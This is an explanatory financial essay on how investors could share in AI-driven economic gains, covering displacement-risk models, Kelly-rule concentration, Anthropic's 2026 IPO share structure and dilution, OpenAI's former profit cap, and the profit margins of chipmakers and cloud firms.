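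*Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, 2012) presents a model in which innovation reduces the profits of existing firms and makes older workers' skills less valuable, while later innovators gain. Today's investors would like to own part of those gains as insurance, but they can't buy shares in companies that don't exist yet. The paper uses differences in consumption between generations to estimate the size of this risk, and finds that the data support the model.

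Owning the innovating company doesn't give investors all the gains from innovation either. *Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018) argues that some go to the innovators themselves, who cannot sell claims on their future ideas. For example, an AI company's shareholders own its current models, but not a company that its best researcher leaves to start.

Investors may have received some compensation for the risk. In the 2015 study, Gârleanu and colleagues estimated that displacement risk accounted for about a third of the extra return that shares earned over safe assets between 1966 and 2012. That extra return is an average over decades of fairly gradual change and could be far too small to cover a sudden displacement by AI.

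### Companies that grow before they list

A new company often grows fastest while it is still private. Its founders, early employees and private investors get most of the gain from that growth, and an index fund can buy shares only after the company lists. Trammell reports that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. The figures come from Federal Reserve data on closely held companies outside finance.

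The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in things like software and research. Outsiders find these hard to assess, and a company may lose its advantage if it publishes the details. Large private investors can examine the technology before they buy, so they will often pay more for the company than the public would. Trammell expects the trend to continue if technology becomes an even larger share of company value. Extreme inequality would strengthen the trend, because companies would have little reason to list if most people had almost no money to invest. But AI might make private companies easier to value, or make it cheaper to pool many people's small savings.

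Two companies went against the trend by listing in 2026, but both were already enormous by then. The rocket company SpaceX listed in June, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, began trading on November 19. At its offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, judging by the share price and market value in MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Vanguard's estimates of Anthropic's index weight imply that the whole US stock market is worth roughly $70 trillion to $100 trillion, so Anthropic equaled more than 1 percent of the market before ordinary index funds could buy its shares directly. Some funds had an indirect stake, since listed companies can own shares in private ones.

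Each index provider sets its own rules for adding newly listed companies. Nasdaq cut the usual wait for its index of 100 large companies from at least three months to 15 trading days, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX, Big IPOs Are Set to Gain Fast Entry to Nasdaq 100* (2026). FTSE Russell used to assess new companies at quarterly reviews, but the largest can now enter after five trading days, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Gets a Route for Faster FTSE Russell Index Inclusion* (2026). S&P considered changing its rules but decided not to.

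| Index | Usual earliest entry for a very large new company | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar US Total Stock Market | After 5 trading days | About 0.05% to 0.15% of a fund at first |
| FTSE Global All Cap | After 5 trading days | About 0.10% to 0.15% of a fund at first |
| MSCI indexes | After 10 trading days | Small at first, because of the low free float |
| Nasdaq-100 | After 15 trading days | Joins on December 21, 2026 |
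| S&P 500 | After 12 months, if profitable | November 2027 at the earliest |

Vanguard based its estimates of the initial weights on a free float of 5 to 7 percent. The S&P 500's profit test requires positive earnings in the latest quarter and in the last four quarters combined. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) explains that the Russell 1000, another index of large US companies, could add Anthropic on December 11. This is later than the five-day rule would suggest because the listing came so close to a scheduled review.

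Under Vanguard's timetable, its total-market and world funds would have bought Anthropic at the close on November 25, when the shares were below $83. By December 3 the shares had reached $121.04. That is a gain of nearly half, but on a holding of 0.1 percent of a fund, it adds only about 0.05 percent to the fund's value. Faster entry has therefore done little so far to give index owners a share of Anthropic's growth.

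The weight will rise as insiders sell and the free float grows. Index funds will then have to buy more shares, whatever the price. Even the first purchases are large compared with the number of shares available. Business Standard reports one estimate that index funds could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic shares in the first month, and another that their purchases could equal 29 percent of the shares sold in the offering. Other traders know roughly when this buying will happen and can push up the price beforehand.

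### Chen's model of a sudden displacement

Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* turns the gradual displacement of the 2012 model into a sudden event. A typical household and a group of AI owners split the economy's total consumption. In a normal year, total consumption grows 2 percent and the split stays the same. Each year there is also a small chance of a "singularity", a leap in AI that raises total consumption by half but cuts the household's consumption by 25 percent. This can happen more than once, and after a second singularity the household would consume 44 percent less than at the start, apart from normal growth.

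The household can buy AI stocks, which initially pay 15 percent of all dividends from listed companies, and other stocks, which pay the remaining 85 percent. In a singularity, a fifth of the other stocks' portion shifts to AI stocks, raising the AI portion to 32 percent. Total dividends also grow by half, so AI dividends become 3.2 times as large and other dividends 1.2 times as large.

AI stocks therefore pay most when the household is poorest. The model sets $\gamma$ = 4, so an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after its consumption falls by a quarter. This makes AI stocks valuable as insurance, and the household will pay more for them than their average dividends would justify. The household discounts each future year by another 4 percent, in addition to the effect of growing richer. These are the resulting prices:

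| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | Price-dividend ratio, AI stocks | Price-dividend ratio, other stocks | AI ratio divided by other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Extinction risk makes AI stocks less attractive, because insurance is useless to a household that doesn't survive to collect it.

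AI stocks are expensive insurance against a singularity. With a 1 percent chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, they return about 5.8 percent in a year without one, compared with about 9.7 percent for other stocks. To fully offset the 25 percent loss, a household would need extra AI stocks worth about twice its yearly consumption. One household might manage this, but all households could not do so at once, because someone has to take the other side of the trade.

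The missing asset is restricted equity, such as founders' stakes and shares in private companies. If the household could buy it, it could share in the AI owners' gains, and most of the price gap between AI stocks and other stocks would disappear.

Chen's paper also gives an approximate formula for the price-dividend ratios, but it exaggerates the gap. With a 1 percent chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, it gives AI stocks a ratio of about 76 instead of 26.5. The formula assumes that AI dividends would grow 3.2-fold in every singularity, but they would grow only about 2.1-fold in the second, because AI stocks would already have a larger share of the total. The ratios in the table come from an exact calculation that allows for this.

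In the model, a broad index fund keeps pace with the economy in a singularity. Dividends from listed companies always add up to total consumption, so if a fund holds both kinds of stock in proportion, its dividends rise by half, just as the economy does. The household's loss comes mainly from its labor income. But the model gets this result for index funds by leaving out dividends from restricted equity, which is supposed to be the source of the AI owners' gains. If private firms took profits from listed ones, an index fund would fall behind, as *Drifting apart* found has happened in the past.

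AI wrote most of this paper. Chen supplied an outline and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts, fixed a handful of errors, and wrote the preface and most of an appendix. Chen writes in the preface that Proposition 3 is incorrect as written. The proposition is that a sufficiently cautious household would block AI development because it can't insure against displacement, even if it is more likely to gain than lose. Chen says the result holds if extinction risk is left out. The stock prices don't depend on the proposition.

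Shares offer limited insurance against a larger singularity. Suppose output grows tenfold and the household's share of it falls to a twentieth of its previous level, so that its consumption halves. The model then gives no finite price for AI stocks, because the household would pay almost anything for income in that event. A 30 percent tax on AI owners would help much more than shares. Even if the government wasted 27 percent of the revenue, the household would consume 3.5 times as much as it did before the singularity.

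Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015. That fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because technology companies' earnings have also grown faster, and investors may simply expect high profits from AI companies or be overpaying for them.

### How far to concentrate

An index owner who worries about displacement could move some money into AI companies and use the Kelly rule to choose how much. Under this rule, an investor maximizes the average logarithm of wealth, which gives the fastest long-run growth when similar bets repeat many times.

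Suppose that over some period a basket of AI shares has a 40 percent chance of ending up worth three times as much as the same money in an index fund, and a 60 percent chance of ending up worth a fifth as much. On average it beats the index by 32 percent. If an investor puts a fraction $f$ of their wealth in the basket and the rest in the index, the rule chooses the $f$ that maximizes

$$0.4 \ln(1 + 2f) + 0.6 \ln(1 - 0.8f)$$

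The best share to hold in the basket is 20 percent. Over many such periods, an investor with that share would beat the index by about 3 percent per period. With 40 percent in the basket, nearly all of that advantage would disappear. An investor who put everything in the basket would lose about 41 percent per period relative to the index in the long run, despite having the highest average result. A few very lucky investors would pull up that average, while most would lose nearly everything.

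Trammell uses the Kelly rule to predict who will own most of the world after full automation. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investment opportunities, people who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly end up with nearly everything, given enough time. If the rich have access to better investments, the winners will be those who follow the rule and start out richest. Someone who starts with little and wants a large share of future wealth would have to take more risk than the rule recommends, and Trammell says they would probably go bust.

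The Kelly rule matches the preferences only of someone with $\gamma$ = 1. With $\gamma$ = 2, the best fraction in the example is about 10 percent.

But the risk of losing wages to AI can greatly increase the share the Kelly rule puts in the AI basket. Suppose the investor also expects future wages worth as much as all their savings if the basket does badly, but will lose those wages if it does well. The rule then puts 70 percent of their savings in the basket. Buying the basket to offset lost wages is the insurance motive in Chen's model, and it is strongest for people with few savings and jobs that AI could do.

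Transformative AI may also happen only once, so an investor who bets too much may be unable to recover the loss through later bets. Nobody knows the odds, either. If the basket's chance of success is 30 percent instead of 40, it still beats the index by 4 percent on average, but the best share to put in it for an investor without wages falls from 20 percent to 2.5 percent.

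## Shares in AI developers

An investor who thinks an index fund holds too little AI can buy shares in the companies that build the models. Until Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the US public could own part of a leading developer only through a larger firm, such as Google's parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic's filings show in unusual detail what a developer's shareholders own and who else has a claim on the company.

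### What an Anthropic share entitles its owner to

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must weigh profit against other aims. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of everyone the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

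The directors can therefore lawfully choose a less profitable course. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would give up for safety, so buyers may find it hard to estimate the amount in advance. A small shareholder could not sue alone over how the directors balance profit against other aims, because section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires those suing a listed company on these grounds to hold together at least 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

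Anthropic also separates the claim on profits from the power to vote. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total |
| N | Mainly suppliers and other business partners | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote |
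| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, and the general vote fills the other three. The founders' single share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, so the public cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors.

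Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Once most of the founders have left, their special share disappears and the board splits into three groups with three-year terms, according to Reuters in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An outsider who bought up the shares would then need several years to replace the directors elected by shareholders.

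Formal rights don't reliably predict who would win a dispute. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. Investors had influence because OpenAI needed their money. A developer that could fund itself entirely from its profits would have less reason to listen to them.

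Anthropic has no plans to pay dividends soon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026). For now, a shareholder can get money out only by selling to someone else. The directors decide when to start paying dividends or buying back shares, and public shareholders cannot force them to do so.

### Creditors and suppliers come first

Anthropic has to pay its suppliers before its shareholders. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion in early November, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure and spread over about two decades. The final prospectus puts the total at roughly $900 billion. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026.

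Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, it would take in $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due. It can cover the difference for some time, because it had about $131 billion on hand before the offering, by Mowshowitz's account, and expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. But it ordered this capacity for a much larger business than it has now.

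Large fixed payments make profits very sensitive to revenue. Suppose a developer owes $70 billion a year for computing power and has no other costs. Revenue of $80 billion leaves shareholders a profit of $10 billion. If revenue rises by a quarter, to $100 billion, profit triples to $30 billion. If it instead falls by a quarter, to $60 billion, the company loses $10 billion.

Some suppliers are also lenders. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic for about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion toward the rent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion, and Broadcom's claim to that money would come before shareholders'.

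Broadcom was also one of seven suppliers that together bought $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering. Google and Nvidia bought the most, at $10 billion each. The suppliers have the same claim on profits as public shareholders, but most can also earn money from their contracts with Anthropic, even if its shares do badly.

### How many shares there are

Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 in the base offering. The price rose 17 percent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Dividing the value by the closing price gives the number of shares:

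$$\frac{1.75 \times 10^{12}}{83 \times 1.17} \approx 18 \text{ billion}$$

*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the final prospectus gives 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering and the sale to suppliers. Anthropic (2026) announced at the closing that the banks that ran the offering had used their option to buy another 147 million. That brings the total to 13.37 billion.

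The 18 billion also includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Cape Fear Advisors added up the prospectus's table of these shares and got a total of 18.14 billion, or about 18.28 billion with the underwriters' purchase. News reports valued the company at both $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion at the same $83 price because they used different share counts. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, gave the $1.5 trillion figure, which comes from the larger count.

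Many of the shares Anthropic has promised are for employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counts options to buy 1.77 billion shares at an average of $2.91 each, and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which become shares if the employee stays long enough. Amazon holds notes that can convert into another 1.55 billion shares at about $3.37 each, but a cap on its ownership delays the conversion. Most of the other promised shares are for a donation matching program and past acquisitions.

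If Anthropic issues all these shares, the total will rise from 13.37 billion to 18.28 billion, and the fraction of the company that each current share represents will fall by 27 percent. In return, the company will receive only about $5 billion, from employees who exercise options. Amazon will pay nothing more, because it paid for its notes years ago. Buyers could read about this dilution before the offering, so the share price probably reflects it. Multiplying that price by 13.37 billion does not give the price of the whole company, because it leaves out the shares yet to be issued.

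Another 847 million shares belong to the Public Benefit Fund, which a wholly owned Anthropic subsidiary holds. They are part of the 13.37 billion shares, but accountants leave them out because shares a company owns in itself have no outside owner to pay. If the fund gives them away, their new owners will share in the profits.

Each share is a very small fraction of the company, even when the company is enormous. If Anthropic earned $1 trillion a year and paid all of it to shareholders, the payout across 18.28 billion shares would be about $55 per share a year.

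### What a 5 percent yearly issue does to an owner

The promised shares are only those that Anthropic has already committed to. Developers that need more chips and staff will probably keep issuing new ones. If the number of shares grows 5 percent a year, an owner who neither buys nor sells keeps this fraction of their original stake after ten years:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1.05}\right)^{10} \approx 0.61$$

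The number of shares would rise from 13.37 billion to 21.8 billion. If Anthropic also issued all the shares it has already promised, there would be 29.8 billion, and today's owner would have 45 percent of their original fraction of the company.

A 5 percent annual increase in share count isn't extreme for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. The new shares it sold in November, including those for the suppliers, increased its share count by about 12 percent at once. Its existing restricted stock units alone would add about 2 percent a year if they turned into shares over four years.

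The owner's loss depends on the price of the new shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 and has 100 shares. If it sells five more at $1 each, it is worth $105 and every share is still worth $1. If it sells them at 50 cents, it is worth $102.50 and each share is worth just under 98 cents. The table repeats this for ten years and leaves out all other changes in the company's value.

| Price the company gets for new shares | Value of one old share after ten years (start = 100) |
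|---|---|
| Full value | 100 |
| Half the value | 79 |
| Nothing | 61 |

Shares given to employees are closest to the last row if one counts only cash. But the employees do work in return, and if the work is worth more than the shares, the other owners gain. The same is true of cash the company spends on chips. A developer whose profits grow tenfold relative to total output can issue 5 percent more shares each year for a decade and leave its early shareholders with six times their original claim on output. Dilution does the most damage when a company has to raise money after its share price has collapsed.

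### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and set up a business in 2019 to raise money from investors. Its announcement, *OpenAI LP* (2019), limited the earliest investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors.

Under the cap, an investor who put in $10 million had something like an ordinary share until their returns reached $1 billion, and then had no further claim, like a lender whose loan has been repaid. If the uncapped stake would have paid $10 billion, the investor would have received a tenth of that. Investors with such a contract keep the full gain from moderate success but give up most of the gain if AI transforms the economy.

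OpenAI also warned investors that they might lose everything, and advised them to think of the investment almost as a donation. On its page *Our structure*, it said it would be hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The warning about money applies to every financial asset, though companies don't usually give it to prospective investors.

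In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation, the successor to the original nonprofit, received 26 percent and kept the right to appoint the directors. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. OpenAI has since raised more money, so the Foundation and Microsoft probably own smaller fractions now.

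The new structure replaces the old limit on returns with a weaker restriction. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), the Foundation will receive additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Those shares would dilute everyone else's holdings.

The public still can't buy OpenAI shares on a stock exchange. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. It said it had not decided when to list and that it might be a while. Investors can own a small part of OpenAI by buying Microsoft shares. In October 2025 Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, or roughly 3 percent of Microsoft's own market value, so a tenfold rise in OpenAI's value would have raised Microsoft's share price by only about 30 percent.

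### Developers inside larger firms

Three other leading American developers belong to larger listed companies. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Meta develops its own models, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Shareholders in these companies have no separate claim on the AI division's profits.

If an AI division makes up a fifth of its parent's value and grows tenfold while the rest stays the same, the parent's shares become 2.8 times as valuable. The gain is smaller if AI also takes customers from the parent's older business, as chatbots might do to a search engine. If the division fails, the shareholder loses only a fifth of the investment.

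A parent company with large profits can pay for chips without selling new shares, which protects its owners from dilution, but even the biggest firms may find that their profits aren't enough. In October KSL reported that Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to fund its AI expansion.

### How much profit the price requires

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Investors who value the company at $1.75 trillion are therefore paying almost entirely for future profits.

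Suppose investors in Anthropic want a 10 percent yearly return and get no dividends for ten years. The company would have to be worth $4.5 trillion at the end of those ten years, 2.6 times its starting value. If a mature company sells for 20 times its yearly profit, Anthropic would need to earn about $227 billion a year after tax by then. If it also issued 5 percent more shares every year and got no cash for them, it would need to earn about $370 billion.

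| Profit needed per year | At $1.75 trillion (first day) | At $2.2 trillion (December 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Now, at 20 times profit | $88 billion | $110 billion |
| In ten years, no new shares | $227 billion | $285 billion |
| In ten years, 5% more shares a year for no cash | $370 billion | $465 billion |

At a 25 percent profit margin, a profit of $227 billion would require revenue of about $900 billion. That is 13 times Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $68 billion, and reaching it in a decade would take growth of about 30 percent a year. Many small companies have grown that fast, but very few have done so from a base that large.

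Other estimates also depend on growth continuing for years. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) of 40 to 50 percent. PitchBook put the margin in the second quarter at about 44 percent. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, the first-day value would require roughly $630 billion to $820 billion in 2030.

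In an October article in the same series, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) estimated the ten-year return to a buyer of Anthropic shares at a company price of $2 trillion. It assumed that after next year, revenue would grow as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. If next year's revenue is about $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2 to 4.5 percent a year, less than the roughly 5 percent available on a Treasury bond. If it is about $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4 to 13.9 percent a year. The return depends heavily on next year's revenue, and Anthropic's record is too short to show which figure is closer.

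In a boom, investors would want a higher return. In the index-fund example with $\gamma$ = 2 and growth of 10 percent, they required 21 percent after inflation, and the price-dividend ratio was about 9. Under those conditions, a company valued at $1.75 trillion today would have to be paying out about $1.3 trillion a year in ten years, in today's money, to justify its price. World output would by then have grown from about $120 trillion to about $310 trillion, so the payout would equal 0.4 percent of it. That may be achievable, but economic growth alone would not make up for overpaying for the shares.

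### Why developers might not keep the profits

The price of any given AI capability falls very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a particular benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

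At that rate, a developer that sold the same capability to the same customers for the same tasks would lose more than 90 percent of its revenue in a year. To keep its revenue steady, it has to sell 13 times as much or offer something better. Anthropic's revenue has so far risen despite the falling cost of old capabilities, growing twelvefold in a year. Existing customers explain much of the growth. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

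Falling prices don't necessarily reduce profit margins, because running costs fall too. But they shorten the time a developer has to recover what it spent on a model, and competitors shorten it further. Raschka (2026) calculates from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

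Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns extra profit only until an open-weight model matches it. To repay the investment, it has to earn about $3.3 billion a month above its running costs if its lead lasts three months, or about $0.8 billion a month if it lasts a year. Benchmarks probably understate the lead, since customers also care about reliability and support, and some would find it expensive to switch. But a company that wants a simple task done cheaply may need nothing more capable than last quarter's models.

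A company can download an open-weight model for free but still has to pay for the computing power to run it. Competition from such models therefore takes profit from developers without necessarily taking any from the owners of chips and data centers.

History also suggests that innovators keep little of the value of their inventions. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the total benefit of technological advances in the US between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. The 2.2 percent counts only profit above the normal return on capital, so a developer that builds expensive data centers could also earn that normal return on them.

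If AI developers together kept 2.2 percent of the benefit and Anthropic got a third of that, it would need AI to produce benefits of about $31 trillion a year, about a quarter of today's world output, to make a profit of $227 billion. Transformative AI could produce benefits on that scale, so Nordhaus's finding doesn't prove that the shares are overpriced. But the share price is justified only if AI has an enormous effect on the economy or Anthropic can keep an unusually large share of the gains.

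The second is possible, because 2.2 percent is an average over very many innovations. Some companies have done far better, usually because of patents, customers who could not easily leave, or a product that became more useful as more people used it. Anthropic's customers can use several developers' models at once, so they are harder to lock in.

### What could protect a developer's lead

AI that speeds up its own development could make a developer's lead last. Mowshowitz calls this Anthropic's core business plan. In its November amendments, the company first warned that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, and then announced that it had met that definition. It based the announcement mainly on what it expected from future models.

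Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and its AI doubles the speed of its research while the other continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader has made as much progress as the other would make in two years, and the gap has grown from three months to 15. The leader could charge much more for a model so far ahead and use the money to buy more computing power.

If both developers double their speed, the follower still reaches each capability three months after the leader. But the gap between their best models doubles, because the leader now makes twice as much progress in those three months. Customers who need the most capable model might pay more for it, while those satisfied with an older one would still wait only three months for the follower to match it.

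The value of a leading developer's shares depends mainly on how quickly followers can learn from it. Followers can hire the leader's staff, read its research or train on its models' outputs. A developer could make this harder by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would lose the revenue that model could have earned from customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve self-improving AI. This implies that Anthropic expects some rivals to achieve it, in which case much of the gain might be spent on a more expensive race.

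Anthropic's public purpose could also shrink any lead it has. EconoTimes reported that safeguards against model theft had delayed the training of a frontier model by more than a month. But better security might protect the lead, since a rival that stole the model would catch up at once.

Scarce computing power is the other main protection. According to Anthropic's prospectus, capacity rented at short notice costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts. A newcomer with an equally good model would have to pay the higher price or wait for new data centers. While the shortage lasts, a developer with long contracts at old prices has an advantage that a cheaper or better algorithm would not remove. Its suppliers can end that advantage when the contracts expire, and Anthropic needs so much more capacity that it will have to sign new ones long before then.

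The evidence so far is stronger for rapid growth than for lasting profits. Anthropic's sales show that customers will pay for better models even as old ones become cheap. But to turn that revenue into large dividends, the company would have to keep those customers without spending heavily on the next model, and it has not yet shown that it can.

### Developers' shares in each scenario

In the competitive AI scenario, developers' shares could do badly even if AI transforms the economy. Anthropic would owe its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars while rivals pushed its prices down. PitchBook estimated that if Anthropic's gross margin fell below 35 percent, its shares would be worth 70 to 81 percent less than its $965 billion valuation implied. An index fund would at least own many of the companies that used the cheap AI.

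Shares in AI developers do best if AI profits are concentrated, but the investor still has to own the right developer. Suppose three developers are each worth $1 trillion, and one of them ends up worth $10 trillion while the others fail. An investor who put the same amount into each has 3.3 times their money, while one who picked a single developer at random has a one in three chance of ten times their money and otherwise loses everything. If the public can't buy shares in the winning company, neither investor gains anything.

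Even shareholders of the winning developer would depend on directors they can't choose. A public benefit corporation with trillions of dollars in profit could spend much of it on its public purpose, and its founders and trustees would have the votes and a legal basis to do so. Governments might also tax such profits heavily or demand a stake in the company.

If the state controlled AI, the share might keep its legal form while the state decided which models the company could sell and what it could charge. Class A shareholders would have little power to negotiate with the government because they don't control the board. Much would depend on whether the founders and trustees put the shareholders' interests ahead of an agreement they thought was safer for the public.

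In the delayed AI scenario, a developer's main problem is the long contracts that protect it during a shortage. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, its cash would cover the gap for a while, but it would still have about $830 billion of commitments after the first year. It could lose some of its financing at the same time, because Google can make part of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic would have to renegotiate with its suppliers or issue new shares at a low price.

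## Chipmakers, data centers and power companies

Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion on computing power, which is future income for its suppliers. These suppliers can do well even if open-weight models eliminate developers' profits. But suppliers have competitors too, and much of the equipment loses its value within a few years.

### Where a dollar of AI spending goes

AI developers usually rent computing power from cloud firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own or lease data centers. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a typical large campus for training AI at about $8.2 billion. Such a campus draws 200 megawatts, as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 US homes. About 68% of the owner's investment goes to chips and other computing equipment, 27% to the buildings, and 5% to substations and the grid connection.

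Nvidia, a US company, designs many of the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them using machines from the Dutch company ASML. If Nvidia received 50 of the 68 cents, at its current margins it would keep about 33 cents as operating profit, spend 4 on research and overheads, and pay 13 to its suppliers. If TSMC got 5 of those 13 cents, it would make an operating profit of about 3 cents and put about 1.5 cents into new plants and machines. ASML would receive only part of that 1.5 cents. The 50 and the 5 are assumptions, but Nvidia would make the largest profit under any realistic split.

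| Step | Company | Gross margin | Operating profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | about 44% | −3% |
| Chip designer | Nvidia | 74.8% | 67% |
| Chip manufacturer | TSMC | 66.4% | 58.7% |
| Toolmaker | ASML | about 53% | about 35% |

The Nvidia figures come from its results for the quarter ending October 25, 2026. The TSMC figures come from *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压* (张), a Chinese news report on its third quarter. The ASML figures are for 2025, and Anthropic's gross margin is PitchBook's estimate for the second quarter.

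Cloud firms are spending so much on construction that cash flow is a better measure of their finances than margins. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $62 billion in the year to September, down 70 percent from the year before.

Power companies earn less than chipmakers. US states usually set local utilities' prices so that shareholders earn roughly 10 percent a year on the money they invest, whatever the electricity is worth to the customer. Companies that sell power at market prices can earn more during a shortage. In a year, the 200-megawatt campus would use about $120 million of electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour, while its computing equipment could lose $1 billion in value. Its owner would pay double for power rather than leave the chips idle.

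### Which step is hardest to copy

Nvidia has the highest margin, but chip design is probably the easiest of the three hardware steps to copy. Google designs its own AI chips and has begun selling them to other companies. Amazon also has its own, and Anthropic has agreed to use up to five gigawatts of them. Nvidia still benefits from the software that many developers wrote for its chips. It also reserves scarce manufacturing capacity in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

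A rival with an equally good chip design would still need a factory to make it, and most designers of advanced chips depend on TSMC. A competitor to TSMC could buy the same machines but would need years of production to learn how to make complex chips with few defects. ASML is even harder to replace. It is the only company that sells machines that print the smallest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and anyone copying them would need the experience of both ASML and its specialized suppliers.

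ASML's margin is nevertheless lower than Nvidia's. It has only a few large customers, and they can delay buying its newest machines. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to wait until 2030 to adopt the latest generation, because it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough by then. A high margin therefore shows how much customers will pay now, but is a poor guide to how long the advantage will last. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent in the next quarter.

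### Why an owner of chips has to earn the money back quickly

AI chips can work for years, but they lose value as they age because newer chips do more with the same electricity. If a site can't get more power, its old chips use electricity that better ones could use. A shortage of grid connections can therefore lead owners to replace working chips sooner.

Better software, however, can make a chip more useful after its owner has bought it, which is true of few other machines. An old chip can run this year's model, which may do more valuable work than last year's, so the chip's rental price might hold up or even rise while computing power is scarce.

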